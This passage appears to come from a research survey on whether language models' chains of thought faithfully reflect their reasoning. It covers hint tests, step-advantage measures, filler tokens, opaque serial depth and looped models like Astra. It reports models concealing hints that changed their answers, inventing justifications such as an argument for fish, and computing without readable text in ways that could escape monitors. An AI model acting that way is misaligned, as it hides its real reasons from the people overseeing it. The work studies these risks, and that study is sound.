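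The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. In the base-16 example, blocking the sentence where the model decided to recheck "20 bits" strongly affected two later sentences, one that noted the conflict and one that explained it, so the later text evidently depended on the earlier text. But the results of this method agreed only modestly with those from restarting the model (average correlation 0.20), and the main analyses used 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model.

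Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning may also fail to remove the idea it expresses. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so an experiment that changes only one sentence can make the idea look less important than it is. The paper therefore also measures what happens when the idea stays out of the whole chain.

### The advantage of a step

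Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, borrowed a measure from reinforcement learning to find out how much each step contributes. Let s be the prompt and everything the model has written so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will end up at a certain answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once it has also written step a. The advantage of the step is

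A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The answer whose probability is measured can be the correct one or, as in most of the study, the one the model originally gave. Du and colleagues estimated each probability by letting the model finish its response 50 times.

Their main example is a chain of thought for a competition geometry problem. The model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first self-check didn't change the probability of the final answer, so its advantage was 0. The second uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. A reader would probably give the two self-checks about equal weight.

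Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it raises or lowers the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty attempts are too few to detect such a change reliably between two neighbouring steps, so the researchers looked for stretches of the chain where the probability stayed level, pooled all the attempts within each stretch, and tested the jumps between stretches. When they split the attempts into halves and used one half to check the other, the check confirmed at least 97% of the consequential steps. If the probability climbs gradually, the method may wrongly attribute the whole rise to a single step.

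Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in the main test set. Those steps came from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and its long "thinking" mode switched off. Nearly every chain for the hardest competition problems contained at least one consequential step, but they were less common in chains for school problems. In a separate test on moral questions, adding an expert's supposed opinion to the prompt cut the share of chains with a consequential step from 58% to 15%.

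A model may need a step even when the step's advantage is zero. Du and colleagues make this point with logical expressions, and the cups puzzle is another example. Suppose a model always tracks the ball correctly by writing down the ball's position after each of two hundred swaps. Its chance of reaching the right answer is close to 100% from the start, so no step can raise it by much. But without the written positions, the model would lose track of the ball.

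For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they conclude that more of the problems are "effectively solved before the response begins" in larger models and in thinking mode. They base this on the share of chains with a high chance of a correct answer from the first step, which rose from 25% to 39% between the smallest and largest models, and from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used its thinking mode. But V(s) depends on everything the model has yet to write, so a high value at the start could mean either that the model already has the answer or that it can reliably work it out in the text.

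Forced answering can distinguish a model that already has the answer from one that still needs its written steps. When stopped early, only the first will give the answer. Restarting the model can find a decision like the one in the base-16 example, which forced answering misses. Neither test alone can show whether an answer depends on the written steps.

### Picking out the steps by reading

Du and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could find the steps that matter from the text alone, without any of these experiments. They asked four language models to judge the advantage of each step, then scored each model on how well its ratings ranked the consequential steps above the rest. A random order would score about 0.02 because consequential steps are so rare. Even a perfect judge could score only about 0.6 because the correct labels are estimates.

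The best judge scored 0.065, about a ninth of that ceiling. Training models for the task helped, but mostly on chains that ended in a wrong answer, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30. They scored at most 0.10 on chains that ended in a correct answer. Part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in chains that go wrong is often the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot.

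The study used only small models. The chains came from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest judge had 32 billion. It also had no human judges, so it doesn't show that an expert or a leading model would do as badly. But there is reason to expect any judge to have difficulty, because the advantage of a step depends on how likely the model already was to reach the answer, and the step's wording may not reveal that. A reader who had seen the geometry model attempt the same problem many times would be much better placed to guess than one who had seen a single chain.

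### Difficulty, size and hidden chains

The studies broadly agree that the easier a question is for a model, the less its answer depends on what it writes. Lanham and colleagues found this with sums, and Boppana and colleagues with exam questions. A larger model's answers also depend less on what it writes, because it finds more questions easy. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models derived from R1 on the recall questions. The probe could generally predict the answer earlier in the larger ones, though results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were almost indistinguishable.

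Whether a model needs the written steps therefore depends on how hard the question is for that model, which fits the argument from depth. A result for one model may not apply to its successor. If a newer model can answer the graduate-level science questions without written steps, its chains on them may be as redundant as R1's are on recall questions.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on leading models whose developers hide the chains. They can't learn anything about a hidden chain by cutting or editing a summary of it. A user can sometimes ask for more or less reasoning and compare the answers, but that only shows whether writing more helps overall.

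The developers could run the tests themselves. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI have already used chains from its own models to study monitoring. A convincing experiment would use questions that range from trivial to barely solvable for the model. The researchers would stop each chain at many points and, from each point, both make the model answer immediately and let it finish its reasoning many times. They would then corrupt early and late steps while keeping everything else the same, and check that the model hadn't restored the original steps later in the chain.

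If the model failed hard questions when its reasoning was cut short, and early errors carried through to its answers, that would be strong evidence that its answers depend on the text. If it gave the same answers when stopped early, the text would be mostly redundant for those questions. Outside evaluators could run these tests without seeing the model's weights if the developer gave them the raw chains of thought and let them restart the model from an edited chain. Only the probes would require access to the activations.

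The amount of computation required is an obstacle. Letting a model finish 50 times from every step of a 300-step chain takes 15,000 attempts for a single answer. Researchers could reduce this by forcing answers first, which takes little computation, and restarting the model only around the points where its answer changes. But they would also have to restart it at some points where the answer stays the same, or they would miss sentences like the thirteenth in the base-16 example.

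## Whether the text names what moved the answer

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, something else may have shaped those steps. In the cosine example, the model chose 0.8 because the user had suggested 4, but it never wrote that down. Researchers look for omissions like this with hint tests. They put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Because they added the hint themselves, they know of at least one thing that could have influenced the answer.

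### The same question with and without a hint

In an example from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers asked again with invented metadata in the prompt that gave the answer as C, Claude switched to C, and its chain of thought didn't mention relying on the metadata. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the metadata probably caused the switch. Claude would have passed the test if it had written that it was using the metadata's answer. If it had stuck with D, the researchers would have left the question out of the score, because they would have had no evidence that the metadata affected the answer.

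A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance. Researchers can estimate how often this happens from how often the model switches to the other options, and adjust the score, much as Guan and colleagues did for their altered prompts.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts that their prompts, for example, attributed an answer to an authority or put the correct options in a consistent position. The models changed their answers to match, but didn't give the reason in their chains of thought.

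Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint on general exam questions and on the graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

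The team thought that a model might mention hints more often if it relied more on its written reasoning. To test this, they trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. The share of cases in which Claude mentioned the hint at first rose by a relative 63% on general questions and 41% on science questions, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively.

In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often made up a justification instead, which is worse than only leaving out the hint. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question about what raises the risk of cancer. The model sees a hint that the answer is fish, then writes a long argument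 for fish.

Anthropic acknowledges that the quizzes were artificial and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. The experiments also covered only two companies' models.

### Higher scores and disagreeing judges

Young tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that they acknowledged hints much more often. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied greatly with the type of hint but little with the model's size.

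| Type of hint | What the prompt contained | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor's belief about the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key attached to the question | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer the automatic marking system expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | An answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4% |

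In Young's study, R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that swayed it, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. He also suspects that his judge, a language model, applied a broader standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint.

The scores depend heavily on the judging method. Young also scored the chains with a method that first searched for telling words, such as a reference to a professor, and used other language models only when it found none. The score for expert opinions was 97.3% with this method, compared with 53.9% with the main judge. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but the main judge often decided that they hadn't presented the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one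 method and seventh under the other.

*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives an example of why judges disagree. The report covers experiments that a person designed and an automated research system at Redwood Research ran. On a contract-law question, R1 worked through the relevant rule, chose option B, and added that the metadata also gave B, "so that confirms". One version of Claude judged this faithful because R1 had mentioned the hint and used it. A later version judged it unfaithful because R1 seemed to have reached B independently. R1 had answered the question wrongly without the hint, so the hint may have helped it reach B, or R1 may simply have done better on its second try.

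Young found another large gap between the chains and the final replies. Judging by a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but in only 28.6% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did so in 93% of its chains and in none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, but the gap may also arise because replies are much shorter and mainly present the answer. A user who sees only the reply will miss most of the acknowledgements.

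### Misleading hints and helpful ones

Models seem more likely to mention a hint when it is wrong. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. This could be because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and so needs explaining, while a helpful one agrees with it.

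The helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. A reader of the chain would see a confident solution without knowing that the hint had contributed to the confidence. But the solution could still be a correct account of how R1 solved the puzzle.

The same difference appeared in all 30 models in the Redwood experiments. The typical gap between wrong and right hints was 34 percentage points. Some of this gap came from the test's design, because researchers can count a correct hint only on questions the model first got wrong, and the model may get such a question right on a second try without help. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint, the typical gap fell to 19 points.

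### Newer models

Reasoning models generally do better on hint tests than ordinary models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found this across several types of hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scores models on how easy their chains of thought are to monitor, a broader measure than whether they mention the hint. With the Stanford professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same family.

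In the Redwood experiments, all 30 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, still followed wrong hints some of the time. This contradicts Anthropic's reports that hint tests no longer worked on several later models because those models rarely followed the hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored a user's wrong opinion but often followed code that appeared to reveal how the test was marked. After examples in which a black square marked the correct answer, it also followed the square 24% of the time when the square was beside a wrong option.

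The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' chains, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so outsiders can't tell whether the summary left out a passing mention of the hint. The result is a good reason for OpenAI to run the test on the full chains, but it doesn't show that those chains omitted the hints. The researcher behind the report was about 85% confident in its basic conclusions and could not reproduce the original figures for R1.

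### Yes to both questions

Researchers can also find signs of unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions comparing facts such as the areas of two cities or the release dates of two films, then asked each question again with the two items swapped. Unless the items tie, exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

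Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, one of them *Puratchikkaaran*. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed. Its chains of thought gave *Puratchikkaaran* different release dates, each of which supported a yes. The researchers later found that the model had not learned when the film came out.

The full set had 7,400 pairs of questions, and each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that group of questions leaned towards yes or no, and its errors went in the same direction. By this measure, 19.6% of pairs were unfaithful for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5.3% for R1. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 16.3% without its extended thinking mode and 3.2% with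 a small thinking allowance. These figures come from an early version of the paper, and later versions report much lower rates for leading models.

More thinking didn't always help. With up to 1,024 tokens for thinking, on 55% of the questions Claude failed to give a clear yes or no in at least one of ten attempts, often because it lacked the information. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 14%, but for some questions Claude made up reasons for an answer instead.

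Contradictory answers don't prove that a model chose its answers before its reasons. As Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, the order of the question might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might determine the answer. In that case the chain would be wrong but faithful. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because a probe could to some extent predict the lean towards yes or no from the model's activations before it wrote anything. Contradictory answers probably arise in both ways.

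The contradictions also took different forms. The researchers read a sample of unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. In 84% of them, the model had reasoned the same way both times but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer. That looks more like a slip than an invented justification. Inventing a date for *Puratchikkaaran* is more serious, because a reader would take the date as evidence.

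### Whether omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. Any short summary of parallel computation will leave out some of the causes. In their view, failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful, but they don't claim that all chains are faithful.

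Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. The researchers have the model answer the same question many times. Let n be the number of attempts in which it switches to the hinted answer, and c the number of those in which it also mentions the hint. Then

faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 20 times and mentions the hint in 2 of them. One chain chosen at random has a 10% chance of mentioning it, but among 16 chains the chance that at least one does is 97%.

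An early version of the paper gives detailed results for three small models that had failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases on the ordinary test. With a hint from a professor, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at k = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was metadata or a black square, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a score that rises with more attempts as incompleteness and a flat one as genuine unfaithfulness.

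The calculation above suggests a problem with this interpretation, because the score rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, whatever its reason for usually leaving it out. A model that concealed the hint in nine of ten chains would produce the same curve as one that ran out of room to mention it in nine of ten. The rising curve does show that the model can mention the hint. That is useful to a researcher who can collect 16 chains, but less useful to most users, who read only one.

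Their other experiment is more informative. They tested whether a chain that doesn't mention the hint can still carry its influence. Let x be the question, h the question with the hint added, c the chain the model writes for x, and c′ the chain it writes for h. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the original question without the hint, followed by the chain of thought it wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the chain must have caused the increase. With the professor's hint, this happened for every model and every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which gives the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

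So these chains influenced the answer rather than just justifying one the model had already settled on. But that doesn't make them accurate accounts of what moved the answer, since a convincing made-up argument for the hinted answer would also raise its probability. In the fish example, the false argument for fish might well persuade a model that had never seen the hint. A reader of such a chain would learn which argument the model used, but not that the model wrote it because of the hint.

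The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is still useful. If a model leaves out a hint but gives other reasons that also influenced its answer, its explanation is incomplete but not unfaithful. That may be enough for a student checking a solution, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model used a stolen answer key.

### Hints that take work to use

Most hints in these tests state the answer, so a model can copy it in one forward pass. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests with clues to questions that models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

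The cups puzzle shows why. Suppose a hint gives the answer only as the option whose number matches the cup holding the ball after two hundred swaps. A model that has to write out the swaps to follow the ball can't use this hint without revealing in its text that it did.

Given METR's result, the low scores on ordinary hint tests show that models often leave out influences that take no effort to use, which could include a user's opinion or a patient's race, but not that a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing about it. A chain of thought can also reveal a clue to a monitor without openly stating that the clue was the reason for the answer.

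### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. If an explanation describes how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

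gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the gain is 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical, business and moral questions, and used five other models to make the predictions. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. The main experiment used the explanations that models give to users, but they reached the same conclusion with chains of thought.

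The explanations helped much less on moral questions (an average gain of 6%) than on diagnosing diabetes (43%). Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

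An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour just because it is sensible, even if it doesn't describe what happened in the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, out of total gains of 30% to 36%. So about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from another model that had only the question and the answer. The remainder is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides, but not very much. The explanations are still useful for predicting behaviour, wherever the information comes from.

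### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists had run a kind of hint test on people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an observer would. In support, they found that observers who were only guessing tended to give the same reasons as the people who had made the choices.

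Mayne and colleagues' comparison of explanations resembles this test with observers. In both, an outsider could produce most of what the explanation contained. That counts against treating a made-up reason as a defect unique to language models, or as a sign that a model meant to deceive anyone.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. The shoppers may also never have consciously thought about the position of the stockings, whereas a model's prompt contains the hint in words, and Young's results show that many models do mention it. But mentioning the hint is easier than correctly reporting that it changed the answer. To do that reliably, the model would have to work out what it would have answered without the hint, and it may be no better at this than the shoppers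 were.

Researchers can also check a model more easily than they can check a shopper, whose first choice of stockings can affect later ones. They can ask the model the same question a hundred times with the hint and a hundred times without it, and it remembers nothing between trials.

### Telling omission from invention

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may contain reasons that influenced the answer, or reasons the model made up to fit the answer. The usual hint test scores both cases the same, so a better test would have to check the reasons the model wrote down.

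A study of whether the text names the hint that moved the answer would need to run each question many times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs, so a single run is not good evidence of faithfulness or unfaithfulness. The study would also need to record separately whether the model mentions the hint and whether it presents the hint as a reason, and to check the judge against human readers.

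They would then have to change the facts that the model gives as reasons and see whether its answer changes. This takes several related questions, because an invented reason can look sensible in a single answer. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about many failures of language models, including flattery, where each reply may seem coherent until someone compares what the model tells users who hold different opinions. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures seemed reasonable until the researchers swapped the men and women.

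Suppose the colleague's note in the train question gives the wrong answer, 11:15, and the model also answers 11:15 without mentioning the note. To get there from 9:40, it writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. If researchers change the note to 11:25 and the model then writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 45 minutes, it is inventing the conversion to fit the note. If the model instead does the same correct arithmetic whatever time the note gives, and only skips its usual check when the note agrees, its text omits the note's influence but still describes the calculation accurately.

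## How much a model can work out without writing

A chain of thought can leave out only what the model can compute without writing it down. That might be no more than copying a colleague's note, or it might include working out a plan. To find this limit, researchers measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately. They call this its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability.

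### Grading problems by human time

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, measured no-CoT capability on easy competition maths problems. He graded each problem by how long a person would need for it and used a method that METR had developed for longer tasks. The method fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

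Here t is the time a person needs to solve the problem, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as that time increases, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every nine months across successive models. If that continued, around the end of 2028 a model would be able to work out, without writing, mathematics that takes a person an hour.

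Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on, to estimate how long each problem would take the median entrant in the AIME, an American contest for strong school students. He thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred timings from real people. If the model overestimated all the times by the same factor, the 3.5 minutes would be wrong but the doubling time would still be right. If its errors grew with difficulty, both would be wrong.

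Contest problems are also often online with their answers, and a model that saw one in training may recall the answer. Leaked problems probably distort a no-CoT score more than a score with written reasoning, because a model that can write out its working would solve many of them anyway. Changing the numbers in the problems, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with school problems, would help show how much of the score comes from recall.

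The time a person needs for a problem is also a poor guide to how many steps a model must take one after another. A person might spend most of three minutes on arithmetic that a transformer can do in parallel. Following two hundred cup swaps also takes a person several minutes, but each swap depends on the one before. A time horizon measured on contest problems may therefore not apply to planning or to following a long argument.

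### Two facts in a row

The simplest test of whether a model can reason silently in successive steps is a question that needs one fact to find another. For example, which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of US states that border Tennessee? Eight states do, and element 8 is oxygen. The question is unlikely to be in any training data, so a model that answers "oxygen" at once probably worked out the 8 in its activations and then used it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model got from Dallas through Texas to Austin, they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin. An odd combination of facts makes such a shortcut much less likely.

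The order of the layers can make such questions hard even for a model that has stored both facts. In one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model has to produce the 8 in one layer and look up the element in a higher one. If its facts about elements are stored in layers below the one where the 8 appears, it can't use them in that pass. Writing "8" solves the problem because the number then enters the next pass at the lowest layer.

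Each further step uses up more layers. If a question requires the number of letters in the element's name, and then the planet in that position from the sun, a model that can give every fact on its own might still fail at the third or fourth step. A fair test would first check each fact separately and count only the questions for which the model gets all of them right. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a missing fact for a limit on reasoning.

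### What meaningless tokens add

Lanham and colleagues found that rows of dots did not help their model. Dots are one kind of filler, which is text that contains no reasoning about the problem. Other kinds include "Lorem ipsum" and the question repeated. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler on common maths and general questions than when they answered directly. But the paper also found that filler can help a transformer as much as a chain of thought does on certain tasks, and it warned against assuming that larger models would still fail to use it.

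Many recent models do benefit from filler tokens. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, made Opus 4.5 answer at once but put a row of numbers ("1 2 3" and so on) between the problem and the answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. The wording of the prompt evidently mattered little. Accuracy was still 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the sentence explaining the filler, and 51.1% when he told the model that the numbers were distractors. These results make it less likely that the gain came from the odd prompt signalling that a correct answer was expected, rather than from the extra tokens.

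The evidence on other models is mixed. A reader of Redwood Research's blog reported no statistically significant gain for DeepSeek V3, in a test that did not account for leaked problems. However, *Reading Between the Dots*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, found that DeepSeek V3 and another open model, Kimi K2, compute over filler when they retrieve facts, combine numbers or manipulate strings of text. When the researchers moved the stored activations at the filler positions from a run on one question into a run on another, the answers swapped accordingly. The dots looked the same in both runs, but the activations held work on a particular question. The researchers could trace that work from the question through the filler to the answer, which a person reading only the text could not do.

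Each filler token gives a model another position at which to compute in parallel. The model runs all its layers there, using attention to draw on the question, and can use the results when it produces the final answer. The filler has to come after the question because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

But filler does not let the model take more sequential steps. In each layer, a filler token can use only what lower layers have computed at its own position or earlier ones, so a result can move up through the layers only once, however many dots there are. A written step can carry a result back to the bottom layer because the model chooses its tokens, whereas the dots are fixed in advance. If the model could choose between dots and dashes, its choice could carry information, and the row would be a code instead of filler.

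In the cups puzzle, filler might give a model room to combine all one hundred pairs of neighbouring swaps at once, but the model would still need the same eight rounds, even with a thousand extra dots.

### Measuring the longest silent path

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how many steps a model can take before it has to write, but engineers can disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a stricter measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network into small operations that each combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of the resulting circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to an output. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.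 Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

Different circuits can compute the same function f, so they use the shallowest:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C.

They also limit the size of C to some power of the number of weights in the network. Without that limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input could make almost any network look shallow. They then mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch of computation between these points.

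Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impossible in practice, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit on its depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the limit ranges from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each can take. For the smallest, the limit is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so filler adds little. Adding 300 filler tokens after a 200-token question raises the limit from about 4,431 to about 4,442.

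The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to decide. They suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or looking at what training rewarded the text for. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) fixes the choice in advance, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training a model. As Redwood Research explains the rule, output counts as interpretable only if it consists of tokens whose meaning the model first learned by predicting human material. The developers also must not add new symbols without such a meaning, or alter the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.

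Ordinary post-training doesn't change the result, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable. This makes the measure easy to apply, but although a model with a low figure has to write often, people may not be able to understand what it writes.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth = L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, T is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 100 layers, a D of 8,192 (2¹³) and a T of 131,072 (2¹⁷), each layer adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. The table compares this model with two variants.

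| Design | Layers in a row without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once for each token | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same 100 layers, run twice for each token | 200 | 17,200 |
| 100 layers, with 300 hidden steps in place of a written chain | 30,000 | 2,580,000 |

In the last design, the model feeds its final activations back in as input without turning them into a token. A model that wrote three hundred ordinary tokens would run its layers just as many times, but its opaque serial depth would still be 8,600, because a person could read a token after every hundred layers.

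Redwood Research reports that no open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, so a model that ran 100 layers twice would be slightly deeper than all of them. Depth in open models has grown so slowly that doubling it equals years of growth. But looping a model's layers doesn't always make it unusually deep, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 once.

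The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high figure because the model performs long sequences of very small operations. Redwood Research considers this result a flaw in the definition. Depth is also only the maximum number of steps a model could take, and training may not have taught it to use them all well.

Greenblatt's no-CoT horizon doubled every nine months, while the depth of open models hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because companies such as Anthropic don't publish the depth of their models. But if the depth of those models also hardly changed, most of the gain came from models learning to do more within each forward pass.

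### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth means running a block of layers several times for each token. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the best-known example, Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* by Geiping and colleagues (2025). Huginn ran its recurrent block an average of 32 times in training and could make use of 64 loops in testing.

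Looping the layers removes the obstacle in the Tennessee question. If the model finds the 8 in a high layer, the lower layers run again and can look up oxygen before the model writes anything. The model still produces a token after the last loop, and it passes no more hidden state to the next token than an ordinary transformer does. Recurrent depth is therefore much less opaque than a chain of thought made entirely of activations.

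Looping also lets a developer add depth without adding weights. But larger looped models have used fewer loops than Huginn. According to the post, Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. This survey is provisional, because the author had a language model write it and had not read most of the papers. It suggests that two or more passes through a big network may currently be a better use of computing power than dozens through a small one, but the author found no direct test at the size of the leading models.

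### What is known about Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer, similar to the design in Geiping's paper, and that OpenAI was limiting the looping to keep the chain of thought legible. The forum post quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 ran 100 layers for each token, Astra would run the equivalent of at most 200, as in the second row of the table. The post's author guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

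If Pachocki is right, Astra is far shallower than a model that does pages' worth of reasoning in its activations. The post argues that depth matters more than how a developer achieves it, so 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. They might be slightly easier, since the second run must reuse the first run's weights.

Greenblatt replied that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI had kept low for now. Pachocki's statement would be true of such a model, even if a little extra training could make it much deeper. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, and training one with more layers is slow and expensive. Greenblatt asked whether Astra could run at much greater depth, whether it was unusually good at reasoning without writing, and whether its design would make it natural to add far more loops in later models.

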